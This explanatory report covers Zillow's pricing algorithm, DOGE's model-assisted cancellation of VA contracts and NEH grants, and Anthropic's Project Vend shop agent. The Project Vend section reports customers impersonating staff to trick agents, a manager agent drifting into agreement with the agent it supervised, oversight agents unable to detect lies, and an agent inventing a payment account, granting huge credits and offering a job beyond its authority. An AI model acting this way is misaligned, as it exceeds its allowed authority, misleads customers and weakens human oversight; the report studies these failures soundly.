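At first, Zillow used the Zestimate only as a starting point for its offers. Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed for investors who sued Zillow, describes the process. Pricing experts adjusted the estimate, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow then made an initial offer, sent a team to inspect the house, deducted the cost of repairs and made a final offer.

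In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer for more than 500,000 properties in 20 markets, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021). An inspector still checked each house before Zillow paid. But investors suing Zillow claimed that the new process no longer involved a pricing expert, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022).

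The investment firm Deepwater found that 38% of Zestimates for houses not on the market came within 5% of the eventual sale price, while 39% missed it by more than 10%. Deepwater expected Zillow to make live offers only on houses it could price accurately, so these figures probably overstate the errors in the offers. Still, a 10% error does little harm on a website, but in a cash offer for a $400,000 house it amounts to $40,000. The owner can accept the offer if it is too high and reject it if it is too low.

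### Why an accurate estimator can lose money

Owners know things about their houses that aren't in a model's data, such as a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour. Mind Matters (2021) partly blames this gap for Zillow's losses. Owners accept offers that are too high and sell to someone else when offers are too low, so the buyer ends up with the worst deals. This is called *adverse selection*.

Suppose that an automated buyer makes offers on four houses and that each owner knows what the house would fetch. (The figures are invented and leave out fees and repairs.)

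| House | Resale value | Offer | Owner's answer | Buyer's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300,000 | $280,000 | Refuses | No purchase |
| B | $350,000 | $340,000 | Refuses | No purchase |
| C | $400,000 | $410,000 | Accepts | –$10,000 |
| D | $450,000 | $470,000 | Accepts | –$20,000 |
| All four | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | Two accept | –$30,000 |

The offers add up to what all the houses are worth, so the estimator is right on average. But the buyer pays $880,000 for two houses worth $850,000.

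The loss shrinks if owners will accept less than their house is worth in exchange for a quick and certain sale. If each would accept $10,000 less, the owner of house B also sells, and the loss falls to $20,000. If each would accept $20,000 less, all four sell and the buyer breaks even. The buyer could also lower every offer by $20,000. Only the owner of house D would then sell, at exactly $450,000, so the buyer would avoid a loss but get one house instead of two. This option was unattractive to Zillow because it aimed to buy and sell 5,000 houses a month.

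Zillow's public evidence of accuracy could not reveal this problem. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer, Stan Humphries, said that when owners turned Zillow down and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from Zillow's offer by less than 1%. That figure left out the owners who had accepted. In the example, the refused offers were too low by $15,000 on average, and checking only those would miss the losses on houses C and D. If the offers that Zillow's customers refused were about right, the ones they accepted were probably too high, unless those owners had accepted less money for convenience. The company needs to check its offers on the houses it bought, which it can do only after reselling them.

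### Raising the offers in 2021

Early in 2021, house prices were rising faster than Zillow's models predicted, so its offers were too low to meet its purchase targets. It made 5.5% before interest on the houses it sold in the first quarter, far above its 2% limit, but it was falling behind its rival Opendoor. Managers responded with a plan to catch up, called Project Ketchup.

The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Jaeger's complaint, reported that Zillow built automatic add-ons into its pricing system, one of which could raise an offer by up to 7%. Analysts assigned to confirm prices found that the system routinely overrode them. A former analyst cited in the complaint said his spreadsheet added an amount he could not change, although he could change other values. On one house he had priced at $800,000, the add-on was $75,000. He said that by September, 90% of offers included an add-on. A former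 data scientist estimated that the add-ons raised offers by 7% to 8% on average.

According to the former analyst, his colleagues complained to the machine-learning team, which insisted that the system was working correctly. He reviewed some of the houses that had not sold after 60 or 90 days and always concluded that they would have sold at his own price. He had a stake in that conclusion, because Zillow judged him on the accuracy of his valuations.

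Much of this remains unproven. The court let most of the case go ahead in December 2022, but at that stage it had to accept the allegations as true. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. Bloomberg and Business Insider also reported employees' accounts of inflated offers, though some of these employees may have spoken to several reporters.

In the four-house example, all four owners would accept if the buyer added $28,000 to every offer, or about 7.5% of the average value. The buyer would get twice as many houses, but its loss would rise from $30,000 to $112,000. Zillow's purchases rose from 1,856 houses in the first quarter of 2021 to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third.

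### Why Zillow closed the business

In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) attributed the $304 million write-down to buying houses for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had yet to buy. It also announced it would cut about 25% of its workforce. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow sold 3,032 houses in the third quarter, less than a third of the number it bought.

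On Zillow's earnings call (2021) that day, chief executive Rich Barton blamed forecasting. The business depended on predicting prices three to six months ahead, and its predictions had missed in both directions by much more than Zillow had thought possible. Zillow had made 5.8% before interest on the houses it sold in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% on those it sold in the fourth. Zillow Offers needed to grow much larger to become consistently profitable, but Barton said that with errors of that size, a larger business could at some point put the whole company at risk. Zillow had also bought homes from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer.

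Employees who spoke to Business Insider instead blamed overeager managers. The size of the write-down is weak evidence for their account. Zillow held roughly 9,700 houses at the end of the third quarter, so the write-down was about $31,000 a house. That is 8% of the quarter's revenue per house sold, which was about $387,000, and it is close to the alleged add-ons. But the write-down also allows for selling costs and changes in the market.

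Evidence also supports Barton's explanation, because the model had priced houses too low earlier in the year, before the largest add-ons. The former analyst believed that the add-ons reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of prices 60 to 90 days ahead, though he could give no specific basis for this. If he was right, the managers were using one forecast to correct another, so the two explanations may overlap.

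Zillow's managers chose to buy faster while they had doubts about the model. Allen Parker, the finance chief, told analysts that "we needed to increase our acquisition pace", according to The Real Deal (2021), even as the pricing model failed to keep up. The same article describes a more cautious arrangement at Orchard, a start-up that lends against the value of a customer's old home. Its software handled about 70% of the valuation process, and people handled the rest, for example when there were too few comparable properties. This resembles review by exception, which would catch an unusual house but not an add-on that raised the price of ordinary houses everywhere.

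### Feedback and the cost of a mistake

The two companies took very different risks each time their software made a decision.

| | Amazon's orders | Zillow's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each commitment | A quantity of one product | One house, about $387,000 |
| Speed of feedback | Days or weeks for goods that sell often | Usually months |
| Reversibility | Stop reordering and discount the surplus | Repair and resell, paying to hold the house meanwhile |
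| Exposure to a market turn | Spread over millions of products | Concentrated in house prices |

Slow feedback made Zillow's rapid growth more dangerous. If Zillow needed four months to learn the result of a purchase, it would buy about another 2,500 houses in that time at its first-quarter pace, but about 12,900 at its third-quarter pace. The early results were also misleading, because the 5.8% return in the second quarter probably came mostly from houses Zillow had bought before the add-ons took full effect. Managers were raising offers while their latest figures showed large profits.

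Zillow may have made the delay worse. According to the complaint, it cut its rates for repair work by about 20% and contractors began to refuse jobs, which left houses unrepaired and unsold. Zillow blamed a shortage of labour and supplies. Business Insider reported that each house cost about $225 a day to hold. At that rate, an extra month would cost $6,750, which is most of a 2% profit on a $387,000 house.

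Zillow also could not stop buying quickly. It announced in October that it would sign no new contracts to buy houses, but it had already signed thousands and bought another 8,594 houses in the fourth quarter. Amazon could correct a bad forecast in the next order, although ordering too much still led to costly clearance sales. Amazon's advantage was smaller for products that rarely sell, since a spare part that sells twice a year provides less feedback than a house.

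Buying more houses also did little to spread the risk. Suppose a company makes 10,000 purchases of equal size and misjudges each by about 10%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about 0.1%. If they all have the same cause, such as an unexpected fall in the market or an add-on in the pricing system, the total is off by the full 10%. Amazon's errors were closer to independent because a mistake in ordering socks seldom affects orders for detergent, though a bad data source or a general fall in demand could still affect many products at once.

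A cap on the number of unsold houses Zillow owned would have been more useful than an authority limit on the price of each house, which would not have prevented this kind of loss. Under the cap, Zillow could have expanded only as it resold earlier houses and learned how those purchases had turned out.

### What the companies did next

Amazon kept working on how it orders from suppliers. The University of Washington's *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* describes a method that issues a purchase order each week and plans six weeks ahead. If the plan departs from just-in-time delivery, the supplier compensates Amazon for the extra cost. Amazon's larger automation plans now concern its warehouses. RetailWire's *What Repercussions Will Result From Amazon’s Automation Push?* (2025) cites a New York Times report that executives hoped robots would let the company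 avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033.

Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it had sold its remaining houses faster and on better terms than it had projected. Its forecasts had been wrong again, this time in its favour. It did not resume buying houses and went back to giving advice. Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Unveils Controversial "Offer Strategies" for Buyers* describes a feature, introduced in 2025, that helps buyers decide how much to offer for a house and then suggests that they talk to an agent. The buyer makes the decision and bears the loss if the price is too high.

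## Language models that chose US government contracts and grants to cancel

In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used language models to look for US government contracts and grants to cancel. President Trump had created DOGE that January to cut federal spending, and Elon Musk ran it at first. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a DOGE engineer had a model read contracts and flag those the department could do without. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives, two DOGE employees used ChatGPT to find reasons for ending grants. In both cases, the government maintained that the models only gave advice and that agency officials made the final decisions.

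### How the VA's tool read a contract

On 26 February 2025, Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur with no experience of government or health care, started at the VA on 17 March and wrote the first version of his tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the code and the contracts it flagged. Lavingia told ProPublica that people could not review 90,000 contracts in 30 days. The VA puts the number at 76,000, which at 15 minutes each would take 19,000 hours, or a month's work for about 110 people. The VA has nearly 500,000 employees, though most work in its hospitals and clinics.

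A second ProPublica article goes through Lavingia's prompts, the written instructions for the model. The program kept only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or a few pages. The model first extracted key details, including the contract number and total value. It then read the same pages again, judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel, and gave a reason. Lavingia told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag "soft services", programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and work that the VA's own staff could do. He then put the munchable contracts at the top of the list and gave it to VA employees. In principle this was assisted operation, because the model only made recommendations.

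One of the contracts covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients at several VA medical centres. On the first pass, the model returned "not found" for every field. On the second, it flagged the contract anyway. Its output cited a lack of evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and assumed that the contract was for administrative work. The contract describes the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The tool should have sent the document to a person after the first pass came back empty, but it treated missing information as grounds for cancellation. ProPublica did not report whether the VA cancelled the contract.

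The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including contracts for internet service at VA offices and for a core part of the department's purchasing system. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37 billion together, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

By June 2025, ProPublica had found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. One paid for the upkeep of a gene sequencing machine that researchers used to develop cancer treatments, and another for blood analysis in a VA research project. This overlap is weak evidence that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts overall. If it had picked them at random from its 76,000 contracts, about 16 would have been among the 2,000 on Lavingia's list. Officials were also looking for the same kinds of contracts as the tool, so some overlap was likely even if they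 never used the list. Two dozen is a minimum, though, because the VA had not published a full account of what it cancelled.

### Which errors a better model would cure

The model produced the $34 million valuations by extracting the wrong figures. It sometimes picked the wrong amount from a document that contained several, and sometimes read an outdated version of the contract. A newer model would pick the wrong amount less often, but it would still copy outdated figures. The VA didn't need a model for this step, since USASpending, a public database, lists the correct values. Sorting the output in a spreadsheet would also have exposed the problem, because the same wrong value appeared on 1,100 contracts. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the values.

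Other errors came from missing context. Lavingia said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA already had under contract, while other OpenAI models accepted more than 50 times as much text. A model that read whole contracts would probably have learned what the ceiling lifts were for. But many relevant facts aren't in the contract, such as whether a law requires the service, what other work depends on it, and what it would cost the VA to do the job itself. They resemble the food company's unwritten limit of 14 days for a delivery of boxes. A better model can consider them only if someone writes them down or gives it access to the people and records that have them.

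A better model is least likely to fix the errors that came from the instructions. Lavingia did not adequately define "direct patient care", yet the phrase appeared in some form in nearly every reason the model gave for flagging a contract. For the internet service, the model wrote that connectivity was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", which is true, but a hospital can't run without it. A more capable model might have pointed out the problem, but if it had simply followed the criterion, it would have flagged the same contract.

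The model flagged more than 500 contracts as work that VA staff could easily do. At the time, the VA had a hiring freeze and a goal of cutting around 80,000 jobs. Lavingia told ProPublica that he did not want to cut contracts if the VA would then have to hire people, so his instructions conflicted with his aims. Cary Coglianese, a University of Pennsylvania law professor who studies government use of AI, said such services are often cheaper to buy from outside.

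Revisions made the tool more biased toward flagging contracts. Lavingia thought one set of clarifications probably dated from a day when a DOGE colleague complained that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. ProPublica found that all the clarifications about past errors concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Nobody seems to have added one after the model flagged something the VA needed. If developers correct a tool only for the contracts it misses, it will wrongly flag more of the others.

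Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracts at the Treasury under President Obama, called AI "absolutely the wrong tool for this". The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it covers only this tool, which one person built in two days for an outdated model. ProPublica also reported examples of contracts the tool wrongly flagged, but no error rate. A program that only decides which contracts people should read first can raise many false alarms without doing harm, as long as people do read the contracts.

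### How VA staff reviewed the lists

Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, told ProPublica that the department cancelled or reduced contracts only after multiple reviews by its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff. Lavingia also said that no contract ended without human review, and added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." Such a review was feasible, since spending an hour on each of 2,000 contracts would have taken about a dozen people a month.

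But some VA employees told ProPublica that they had little time to justify keeping a contract on DOGE's list, in one case just a few hours. An internal email limited each justification to one sentence of no more than 255 characters. The employees' accounts and the email concern lists from before Lavingia arrived, so they are only indirect evidence of how the VA handled his.

The two sentences in the ceiling-lift contract on why the lifts matter total 190 characters, so an employee who knew the contract could have defended it within the character limit. But an employee with a long list and a few hours might never have found those sentences. The email also required staff to justify keeping a contract, much as Amazon required its staff to justify changing the software's orders. Under such a rule, a busy reviewer who writes nothing in effect agrees to the cancellation.

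In many cases, VA leaders cut contracts despite staff protests that they paid for vital operations, according to a New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review. But objections sometimes worked. On 25 February, the VA secretary, Doug Collins, announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations. Within two hours, the acting undersecretary for health, Steven Lieberman, sent senior officials a list of over 100 cancellations that he thought could badly damage clinical trials and harm cancer treatment and suicide prevention. The VA then halted all terminations in progress.

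In March, also before the tool existed, the department announced 585 cancellations after what it called a "deliberative, multi-level review". Staff could stop a cancellation that they thought would harm veterans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts*. In February, ordinary employees' objections had failed and a senior official's had succeeded only after the public announcement, which suggests why this option mattered.

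### What the inspector general found

Outsiders struggled to establish even how many contracts the VA had cancelled. Minority staff of the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025) analysed more than 650 terminations between 20 January and 30 May 2025. Lawmakers quoted by ProPublica said the department's own lists contained dozens fewer and had significant errors. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate.

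The inspector general reported in September 2026 that the VA had terminated 435 of the 2,210 contracts under review "for convenience" (Mordowanec, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, 2026). This means the government ended them because it considered that to be in its interest, without having to show that the supplier had done anything wrong. Some were ended only in part. The VA had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775. This may mean that officials considered cancelling them and decided against it. If so, people kept about four out of five contracts, which would be the best evidence that the review was more than a formality.

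The 435 terminations were worth about $1.1 billion, or 1% of the $120.9 billion the VA first reported, according to Oliverio's *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026). A blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), says the inspector general found one contract value overstated by almost $21 billion. If that is right, the VA's problems with contract values went well beyond the model's $34 million errors, though nothing connects this mistake to the tool.

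Heckman's *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (2026) reports that some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews, but that the terminations generally met the requirements. An employee with four hours to review 200 contracts, for example, would have 72 seconds for each. Both findings can be true because a termination for convenience requires no fault on the supplier's part. An official can therefore follow the procedure correctly and still end a contract that a hospital needs.

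The reported figures don't show that any of the 435 terminations resulted from Lavingia's tool. The senators asked about cancellations since 20 January 2025, eight weeks before he wrote it. The 2,210 contracts under review are close in number to the 2,000 or more that the tool flagged, but they may not be the same contracts.

### How ChatGPT supplied reasons for ending grants

More is known about the humanities grants because the recipients sued and obtained DOGE's emails, spreadsheets and testimony. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, set out the facts in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

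The NEH normally awards grants slowly. Expert panels and staff assess each application, a council that includes 26 private citizens makes a recommendation, and the chair decides. By law, the council may let the chair decide alone on applications of up to $30,000, but these grants may total no more than 10% of the year's funds, and the council must review each decision afterwards. Congress thus limited both the size of each grant and the total, whereas Zillow had no limit on the total. The agency almost never cancelled a grant it had awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about 20 years, could recall only a couple of cases.

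In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million ended within days. NEH staff had already rated Biden-era grants by how closely they related to DEI and other subjects that Trump's orders opposed. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE, neither of whom had worked in government or managed grants before, met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Fox then went through the grants that staff had rated as unrelated to those subjects to find more to end.

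Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no, include an explanation and be less than 120 characters long. Fox didn't define DEI and later testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh didn't read the grant applications.

The words "at all" made it easy for the model to answer yes. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It also answered yes for a scholarly edition of laws from ancient Rome. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans but no for a programme on war literature for veterans and others in West Texas.

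McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and answered accordingly. That is possible, but she cites no test of it, and such a broad question could have produced the same answers even if ChatGPT had inferred nothing about Fox. A newer model with a clear definition of DEI would probably not have flagged the project on Roman laws. It would also have identified the projects on Black, Jewish or Native American history more reliably, and McMahon held that ending grants because of those subjects was unconstitutional. As with the internet contract, the instruction would still have been wrong if the model had been more accurate.

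Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into his spreadsheets of grants to end. The final lists combined these answers with the staff's ratings, and 1,057 of the terminated grants were labeled DEI. DOGE also ended several hundred grants without that label, and McMahon said this was because they came from the Biden administration. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. A "no" from ChatGPT therefore did little to protect a grant, since DOGE wanted to end nearly all of them and the model mainly provided reasons for doing so.

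### What the court decided

McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on 7 May 2026, without a trial. Her first ground was that DOGE had no authority over NEH grants. Congress had given that power to the agency's chair, and the president could not transfer it by executive order. The terminations were therefore void, and would have been even if a model had judged every grant correctly.

McMahon also held that the government had violated freedom of speech by ending grants because of their perceived viewpoint or association with the previous administration. It had also violated the right to equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to end. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question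 and adopted the answers. She held that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, those classifications count as the government's own under the Constitution. She also noted that Fox had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had seriously checked whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. The government could not name a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with the model. The recipients had also argued that ending so many grants without considering each one was arbitrary, which would violate the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions. McMahon did not decide that claim because the recipients had already won on other grounds. Her ruling therefore establishes no general duty to check a model's output, and it leaves open how carefully an agency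 must read a model's reasons if it has the legal power to cancel and uses a lawful criterion.

The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. By then, more than a year had passed, and the ruling could not give scholars back the time they had set aside for books. Lee Jasperse, a literature scholar, had lost a research fellowship that depended on NEH money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher, had taken leave from teaching as a condition of her grant and then lost part of it.

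### Approval that exists only on paper

DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed in the signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman at the time, and sent them from email addresses outside the agency. McMahon described his name on the letters as "a fig leaf". McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", but he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and ended others. He had not known that ChatGPT wrote the reasons in the spreadsheet, and he did not think AI was an appropriate way to choose which grants to end.

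McDonald spotted the problem but lacked the power to act on it. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for ending a grant when the stated reason itself made clear that the project had no DEI component. In the same email, he acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Shorter lists or clearer explanations might help a buyer who stops reading after two hundred correct orders, but they would not have given McDonald the power to decide.

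DOGE also hurried McDonald. Fox wrote to him that he was "getting pressure from the top" and asked McDonald to say if he was no longer interested. Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. DOGE had therefore chosen the deadline itself, and this left McDonald, the only person with legal authority, less time to object.

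The VA's approval was more substantial, at least near the top, where Lieberman's objection stopped the February terminations. Lower-level employees who had only hours to review hundreds of contracts may have had the right to object but not enough time to identify problems. Many VA employees also told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decision on a contract. Employees who don't know who decides can't warn that person about a mistake, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

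An organisation can find out whether its approval step works by recording how long people spend on each case, how often they refuse, and what happens when they do. A low refusal rate may mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking. Adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue would help to tell which. Refusals that never change the outcome show that someone else is making the decision.

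The NEH case also shows how easily the relevant records can stay hidden. The letters to grant recipients cited the president's agenda but not ChatGPT's reasons, so a museum could not point out that the model had misread its project. When the recipients sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, and these revealed Fox's question to ChatGPT and the answers he had copied.

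## Anthropic's shop run by a language model

Unlike DOGE, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published detailed accounts of what its model did. In an experiment called Project Vend, Claude runs a small shop for the company's staff. The experiment began in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI agents manage businesses. Claude found suppliers, set prices, managed stock and dealt with customers. The shop lost money in the first phase and did much better in the second, but people still checked every purchase.

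### What Claude did and what people did

The shop started as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius, gave it a starting balance, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the checkout prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Customers could ask it to stock almost anything. One employee's joking request for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, led to a series of similar orders.

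Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and charged Claudius by the hour. In the first phase, they also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose email tool could not send real messages. In the second phase, Claudius could use a web browser to compare suppliers, but Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so it always had to check with a person before buying.

| Step | Claudius | People |
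|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | Decided | Made requests |
| Finding suppliers | Searched and compared | Played the wholesaler in the first phase |
| Buying | Proposed the purchase | Checked it and paid |
| Selling prices and discounts | Decided | Asked for lower prices |
| Delivery and restocking | Asked for help | Did the work |

A person therefore had to approve each purchase. Claudius had much more freedom when selling, because it could give customers discounts without prior approval.

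Human review stopped some bad decisions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. At one, the agent could see only the names of Slack users, so customers created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and used it to persuade the agent to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. A person still controlled the final step, so no order went out. Human review also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing new algorithms after a customer asked the vending machine to find some.

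But checking an agent's purchases does little to limit what it promises customers. During a "happy hour" at one machine, the agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for 1,000 of these, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000. The shop bought nothing in the exchange, so the deal didn't need approval from the person who checked purchases. That person could still have stepped in when the customer tried to spend the credit, but only by breaking the shop's promise. A company that limits what an agent may spend also needs to limit the discounts, credits and refunds it may grant.

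### Losses in the first phase

Claudius was good at finding products. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. It also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances.

Claudius was much worse at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell for $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius said it would abolish discount codes, but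 it was offering them again within days.

Claudius could have avoided mispricing the cubes by looking up their cost, but the discounts were errors of judgment. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please customers. Claudius also invented a payment account and for a time told customers to send payments to it.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't fully understand what caused the episode or why it stopped.

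### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic published a second account, also called *Project Vend*, in December 2025. By then, the shop had branches in New York and London. The company had replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first phase, with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had not trained either new model to run a shop or added new defences against customers who tried to trick them.

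Other changes gave Claudius better information. In the first phase, the shop's history had been too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius had depended on its own notes. Now its inventory system always displayed what it had paid for each item, so it could check whether a discount would lose money. The web browser let it check suppliers' current prices and delivery times, and a customer database helped it track orders.

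Claudius could also create payment links and collect the money before it ordered anything. This protected the shop from a customer who asked for an engraved cube and then refused to pay. It didn't protect it from a price that was too low, because a customer can pay $50 in advance for a cube that costs $80. (These prices are invented.)

To address that problem, Anthropic required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to the customer who had asked for it. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes and writes that it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters".

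The last change was to add more agents. One, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could concentrate on food and drink. Another agent, Seymour Cash, managed Claudius.

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during the second phase, but it is harder to tell which change was responsible. Anthropic kept adjusting the system, and its staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had not improved. With machines in three cities, the company could have required the procedure in one office and not in another, then compared the margins. Without that comparison, its ranking of the changes is the informed opinion of people who watched the shop every day.

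### A manager built on the same model

Seymour Cash was supposed to put pressure on Claudius. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. One of its messages required its approval for all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin below 50%. (The same message put revenue at $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct figure is $12,350.80.)

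After Seymour's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items that Claudius gave away fell by half. But Seymour still granted most of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently. It refused over 100 and granted about eight times as many. Meanwhile, the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled.

A refund can cost far more than a discount. On a $20 item, a 25% discount costs the shop $5 and a full refund costs it $20. Suppose the shop used to grant 100 discounts and 10 refunds a month, giving up $700. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, it would give up $100 on discounts and $600 on refunds, which is still $700. If it had started with 20 refunds a month, the total would have risen from $900 to $1,300. Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers behind its percentages, so the actual total could have risen or fallen.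 Some refunds were probably justified, for example when an order never arrived. If Seymour had been judged only on a target for discounts, it would have looked successful. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite its manager.

In a 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, described how Seymour's strictness wore off. At first, Seymour insisted on the margins, but Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Seymour would agree to an exception. After enough messages, the two held the same view. Petersson suspects that both were still basically helpful assistants, whatever roles they had been given. In a long conversation, their own messages gradually displaced everything else they had to go on. Some nights they exchanged messages about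 "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Anthropic also attributes the problem to Seymour and Claudius running on the same underlying model. Suppose Claudius accepts a false story from each of 100 customers, and Seymour, its manager, accepts one false story in ten on average. If Seymour's mistakes are unrelated to Claudius's, it will catch about 90 of the 100. If it accepts exactly the stories that Claudius accepts, it will catch none, even though its average accuracy is the same. The reality is probably between these extremes, since Seymour did refuse some requests. A company therefore has to test a supervisor on the cases that the first agent got wrong, because testing it by itself can't show how much it adds.

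A supervisor also needs evidence that the first agent lacks. When Claudius told Seymour about a customer's hardship, Seymour had nothing to check the claim against. Andon Labs had a similar problem with its separate oversight agents, which watched for misconduct by reading short stretches of the vending agents' messages. According to Andon Labs, the oversight agents often lacked the context to tell whether a vending agent was telling the truth. A different model in Seymour's place would have had the same problem, though it might have believed different false claims.

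The pricing procedure worked better because it relied on supplier prices, which customers could not change by persuading Claudius to be generous. It also applied equally to every request. It was still weaker than the fixed limits in Pactum's software, because Anthropic imposed it through instructions that the model might fail to follow. The firmest protection would be checkout software that rejects any price below cost.

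### An onion contract and a false election

A procedure helps only with the problems its designers anticipated. One of Anthropic's engineers asked Claudius whether it would agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Seymour responded enthusiastically, researched wholesale suppliers, found prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the market price and the contract price. The shop would owe him $60 if onions cost $0.80 a pound by then, and he would owe the shop $60 if they cost $0.50.

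The shop would thus have been betting on onion prices without ever owning any onions. Another employee told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan. Neither agent had raised the question of legality, although both had all the terms. The price research was sound but didn't address whether the deal was legal.

A better model might know the law and still fail to apply it. The agents also seem to have accepted the employee's account of the law without checking it. The act is aimed at futures traded on exchanges, so a lawyer might question whether it covers a private deal in an office. An authority limit would have avoided the problem. If Claudius could only buy goods for stock and sell goods for delivery, it would have had to refer the proposal to a person, who could then ask a lawyer. The check before each purchase might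 have missed the proposal, since the shop was not going to buy any onions.

The same gap appeared when someone reported thefts from the fridge. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but it offered him a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

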